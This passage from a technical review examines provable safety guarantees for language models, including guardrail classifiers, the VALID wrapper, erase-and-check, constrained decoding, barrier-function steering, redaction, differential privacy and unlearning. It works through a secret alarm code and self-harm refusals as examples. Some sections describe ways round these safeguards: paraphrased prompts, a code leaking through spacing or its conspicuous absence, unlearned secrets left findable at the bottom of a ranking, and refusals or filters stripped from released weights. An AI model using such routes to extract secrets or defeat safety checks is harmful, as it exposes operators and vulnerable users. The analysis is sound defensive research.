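Checking each component separately isn't enough either. In a transformer, every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, which determines the final scores. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Suppose there were no final normalization step, and someone proved that each of these 156 parts can raise the score of 913 after 482 by at most 0.1. Together they could still raise it by 15.6, which multiplies the odds by about six million and would turn a probability of one in a million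 into 86%. A proof of absence would have to show that the parts can't all raise the score at once, and the bounds of Gross and colleagues became loose at this step.

For the alarm code, a proof of absence would therefore have to bound the complete network's probability of disclosure for every permitted prompt and every form of the code. A verifier could do this by comparing the model with a secret-free reference model, using the side-by-side method of Hadad and colleagues. Suppose it proved that after every permitted text, the model gives each possible next token at most 1.1 times the probability the reference model does. The model would then be at most 1.21 times as likely as the reference model to reply immediately with a two-token code. But for a reply of 100 tokens, the factor could reach about 13,800, so the bound for each token would have to be much tighter.

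Two separately trained models would probably differ too much for such a proof. The comparison might be easier if the model learned the code in a final round of training, since the version before that round could serve as the reference. Even then, both models would be far larger than the networks in these experiments.

Refusal is harder to verify this way, because harmful advice has no fixed tokens and a supportive reply may use many of the same words. A model that can answer a nurse's questions about warning signs also needs some knowledge of the subject. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* suggests a different kind of claim, such as that a pathway can't bypass a guard unless a specific internal condition is met. To use this for self-harm requests, the operator would have to prove that every route to harmful content passes through the guard, and that the guard blocks that content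 for every request in the specification.

Somani proposes training a model so that a scattered behaviour moves into a separate, readable module. A refusal module of this kind would be much easier to verify than a circuit found after training. In the quotation mark experiment, however, the original model's other routes to the answer remained after the programs were in place. With both program heads switched off, the finished model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right.

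## Guarantees from filters, wrappers and training

An operator who can't verify a language model can still try to verify something simpler, such as the last layer of a filter, the software that picks each token, or the procedure that trained the model. Such a proof is useful only to the extent that the simpler part controls what users see or what an attacker can extract.

### The last layer of a guardrail classifier

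A guardrail classifier is a filter that scores prompts or responses and blocks those with high scores. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't rule out a proof about one such filter on a defined set of texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempted such a proof for the classifier's last step. A transformer first turns the text into a list of numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its hidden state. The last layer, called the head, then calculates

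score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues collected the hidden states of 10,000 known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each number. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose hidden state lies in the box. Since σ always rises with *z*, and each number can vary separately within the box, the worst point has a simple formula:

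lowest score = σ(Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*).

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the bias *b* is 0, the first number lies in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0.2, 1.5]. The lowest sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38, so the check fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the second range ended at 0.8, the lowest sum would be 0.2 and the lowest score 0.55, so the check would pass. This method, interval arithmetic, is exact here because each number appears only once in the sum.

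The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried a single box around all the harmful texts and separate boxes around clusters of them, each at two thresholds. Every check failed for all three classifiers.

A failing point may not correspond to any real text. A box in 768 dimensions has about 10²³¹ corners, so almost all of it is far from the 10,000 texts inside, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a failing point back into a prompt. They did find real errors, though. Some harmful texts inside the boxes scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.003 with Llama and 0.002 with GPT-2, far below every threshold. Any box that contains such a text must fail, so for the single boxes, scoring the 10,000 texts one by one would have given the same result and also shown which texts caused it.

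Even if a classifier had passed the check, the proof for Llama would have covered only the 23% of new harmful texts inside its single box. The box for GPT-2 contained 83% of new harmful texts but also many harmless ones, which the classifier would have had to flag to pass.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the harmful hidden states, and calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The table compares these estimates with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts. The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between missing harmful texts and flagging harmless ones on the test texts, and the strict threshold is low enough to flag all 100 harmful texts. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

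| Classifier | Estimated coverage, balanced | Harmful texts flagged, balanced | Estimated coverage, strict | Harmless texts flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 | 100% | 59 |

The estimates describe the fitted curves, not actual texts, and for BERT and Llama they are well below the share of harmful texts that the classifier flagged. At the threshold that gives BERT 100% coverage, it also flags more than half of the harmless texts.

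The harmful texts in this experiment did not include requests for help with self-harm, so an operator would first have to collect some. A successful proof would still cover only the head. A request in an unfamiliar language might produce a hidden state outside the box, and ruling that out would require verifying the rest of the transformer.

### Comparing replies with a small guide model

A wrapper, meaning software that checks a model's replies before users see them, can give a guarantee for every prompt if its check partly ignores the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built such a wrapper, called VALID, to keep a model on its permitted subject. It uses a small guide model *G*, trained only on text about that subject. When the main model *L* generates a reply *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, the wrapper returns the reply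 only if

log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*,

where *k* is a limit that the operator chooses. Otherwise the main model tries again, and after *T* rejected attempts the wrapper declines to answer. For every prompt and every reply,

P(the wrapper returns *y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*).

The bound holds because the wrapper accepts *y* only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Each attempt therefore returns *y* with at most that probability, and *T* attempts can raise this limit by at most a factor of *T*. The bound resembles near access-freeness, but the guide *G* doesn't take the prompt as input, so rewording the prompt can't change the bound.

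Suppose *k* is 2, *T* is 1 and the guide assigns each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 0.01. Each token multiplies the bound by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so a ten-token reply has a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴. If a prompt made the main model almost certain to write this reply, the ratio would be far over the limit and the wrapper would reject the reply.

For the alarm code, suppose the guide was not trained on 482913 and gives 482, 913 and the end marker a probability of 0.001 each. With the same settings, the probability that the wrapper replies with only the code is at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ for any prompt. But the code can also appear inside longer replies, and the operator needs a bound on their total probability. For replies of 100 tokens, the factor 2^(*kN*) is about 10⁶⁰, so this bound could exceed one even if the guide almost never produces the code.

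Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all forbidden replies is intractable, so they report the largest bound for any single reply in a test set. For example, they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic reply from the set per year. Such a service answers about 315 million requests a year, so one particular reply would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. A thousand different replies, each at the limit, could together appear about 300 times a year.

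The wrapper also rejects useful answers. In a medical test with Llama-3-8B and a guide of 184 million parameters, a question counted as correct only if the main model got it right and the wrapper accepted the correct answer. The score was 73.4% without the wrapper, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per off-topic reply and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. At the stricter limit, the wrapper rejected about a third of the model's correct answers.

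Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can't detect a reply that is harmful only in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a reasonable answer about tax reports but not about showers. "Yes, that sounds like the right decision" is harmful if the user has just disclosed a plan for self-harm. Emde and colleagues also acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The wrapper is therefore less suitable for a general chatbot than for a banking assistant, which has no reason to discuss self-harm. Even the bank would need to include crisis-line replies in the guide's training data, or the wrapper might reject them.

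### Erase-and-check and constrained decoding

An earlier method, erase-and-check, gives a guarantee for limited changes to a prompt. To protect against up to 20 extra tokens at the end, it runs a filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 versions with one to 20 final tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. So if the filter flags a request, the method will also block that request with up to 20 tokens added to the end. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases, or any request that the filter misses in its original form.

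The repeated checks also increase false flags. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks wrongly block 19% of harmless prompts. Covering extra tokens anywhere in the text takes far more checks, with 166,751 versions to check for three extra tokens in a prompt of 100. Emde and colleagues point out that VALID's bound applies to all prompts, not just to small changes around a given one.

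Constrained decoding works on the output instead. Before drawing each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. To block the alarm code, it tracks how many digits at the end of the text match the beginning of 482913, and forbids any token that would complete the code. The proof's invariant is that the reply so far doesn't contain the code. This is true of the empty reply, and no permitted token can make it false, so no reply ever contains the code. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and zero to five matching digits, a program can check all 768,000 cases. The proof holds for every prompt and any weights.

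However, it establishes secrecy only under the simplest definition, that the exact string never appears. In the earlier example, the model continues 482 with 913 with probability 0.6. Blocking 913 makes every other continuation 2.5 times as likely, including a space or hyphen that could come before the remaining digits. The block also makes 482913 the only six-digit code that the service can't print, so its absence can identify it as the secret.

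Constrained decoding can restrict a model to approved replies when the harm, such as help with self-harm, can't be defined by a list of forbidden tokens. Suppose experts write 50 replies for conversations in which a detector finds signs of risk, and the software permits only tokens that continue one of them. The model then only chooses among these replies, so the experts can examine every possible one. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't cover conversations that the detector misses, and the replies can't respond to much of what the person wrote.

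### Steering the model during a forward pass

Control theory studies how to keep moving systems, such as vehicles, within safe limits. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, applied it to the forward pass by treating the progress through the layers as movement in time. Let *h* be a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token's hidden state, so that *h* must stay above zero. In its simplest form, a control barrier function requires that

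d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

for some positive α. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so an *h* that starts positive never reaches zero.

Silvestre and colleagues steered only the first token, which affects the last one through attention. This requires a more complicated version of the condition, because the steering takes time to change how fast the last token moves. They proved that suitable steering exists for almost every choice of attention weights, as long as the toxicity score is smooth and has no flat spots near or beyond the edge of the safe region. They left the design of the controller to later work and did no experiments.

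Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, added a safety margin to keep *h* above a chosen positive value. They simulated a transformer with one attention head and two tokens that move around a circle. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the earlier method. No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3% went below the required margin of 0.1. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that these violations occurred because the simulation adjusted the token in steps, while the theorem assumes that the controller adjusts it continuously.

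Their mathematical model also leaves out separate layers, rounding and random sampling, and they say that the guarantee doesn't describe a deployed language model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to the hidden states of language models but claims no worst-case guarantee. It notes that later layers and decoding can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the classifier labels safe.

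### Redaction before training

The most direct way to keep the alarm code secret is to keep it out of the training data, but finding every copy is difficult. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined redaction with a second layer of protection for the secrets it misses. Their method masks repeated sentences, so that identical copies count only once, and then masks everything a detector identifies as secret. A more cautious detector marks the remaining records that might contain a secret. The model trains on those records with differential privacy and on the rest normally.

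If the first detector misses a share γ of secrets, and private training has the parameters ε and δ, the combined guarantee for a random secret has

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = γδ + δ₂,

where δ₂ is the share of secrets that the cautious detector misses. With ε = 1 and γ = 10%, ε′ is only 0.16. But if the cautious detector misses one secret in 1,000, δ′ is at least 0.001, and the bound on guessing a six-digit code is about 1,000 times the chance of a lucky guess. The guarantee also averages over possible secrets, so a particular code that the first detector misses gets at best the weaker protection of ε.

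Zhao and colleagues tested the combined method by planting ten random six-digit numbers 20 times each in small dialogue datasets. With perfect redaction, ordinary training left almost no exposure. As the detector missed more secrets, exposure rose sharply under ordinary training but stayed near zero under the combined method, even when the detector missed half of them. GPT-2 predicted text almost as well after the combined method as after ordinary training.

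### Training with differential privacy

At each step, differentially private training calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise.

VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters, went through its entire initial training this way. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a random six-digit code appears in several sequences and nothing else points to it, the guarantee limits an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try as follows.

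| Sequences containing the code | Largest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | No limit |

Repetition matters in practice because the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Documents from most data sources appeared fewer than three times. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much lower. When the developers gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorization. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally give one that occurs in many. The guarantee would therefore not meaningfully protect an alarm code in an email footer that appears in thousands of messages.

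Differentially private training still makes language models much worse. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia. The table combines their results with two of the developers' benchmarks.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
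|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, before any of these AI and science articles existed. VaultGemma was probably trained on the science articles, yet it did no better on them. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data and has about twice as many parameters, also scored about 50% on both kinds of article.

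Some of this loss follows directly from the guarantee, which also limits how well a model can learn rare but useful facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none even at that rate. These thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, because its training batches of about 518,000 sequences make the noise less damaging.

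Privately trained models also tend to state false facts instead of leaving them out. In a reply about self-harm, such a model might invent the phone number of a local service that appears in only a few training documents, unlike a national crisis line, which appears in many. Having ordinary software insert phone numbers from a checked list would be safer.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove information that a model has learned. Retraining from scratch without the secret gives the same guarantee as perfect redaction, but it takes all the compute of training a new model. Other methods use less compute by adjusting the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the secret a low probability.

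A proof that a model has been adjusted to remove a secret would have to show that it is statistically close to a model trained without the secret. Such proofs exist for simple models like logistic regression, where training has a single best solution. Training a language model can produce many different sets of weights, and researchers lack useful bounds on how far an adjusted model is from a retrained one. Developers therefore mostly rely on tests, such as asking for the secret in many ways or measuring its exposure.

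These tests can miss a secret that unlearning has pushed to the bottom of the ranking. If 482913 falls from first to last place among the million possible codes, its exposure drops from 19.9 to zero, but anyone who looks there will find it. A tester should therefore check that the code's rank is unremarkable, not just low. If every three-digit string is one token, scoring all million codes after a given prompt takes only 1,001 forward passes. An ordinary rank is evidence only about the prompts tested, and the code may still be reachable by another route through the network.

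### After the weights are released

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the classifier, wrapper, decoding rule or controller that the guarantees depend on. The guarantees therefore apply only to a service that keeps the weights private and sends every reply through the verified software.

Redaction and differentially private training limit what the weights contain, so their guarantees survive release and further training, unless the new data contains the secret. But the recipient can't check the guarantees from the weights and has to trust the developer's account of the training. If the developer applies differential privacy only in a final round of training, it protects only the data from that round. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that the base model may already have memorized sensitive text, and that open weights make this text much easier to extract.

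Test results for unlearning apply only to the version of the model that the developer tested, and further training may bring the secret back. Test results for refusals have the same limit. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but anyone with the weights can change them, which may remove the refusals. Differential privacy hides only what a model could learn from a few documents, so it can't hide general knowledge about self-harm, which comes from many.
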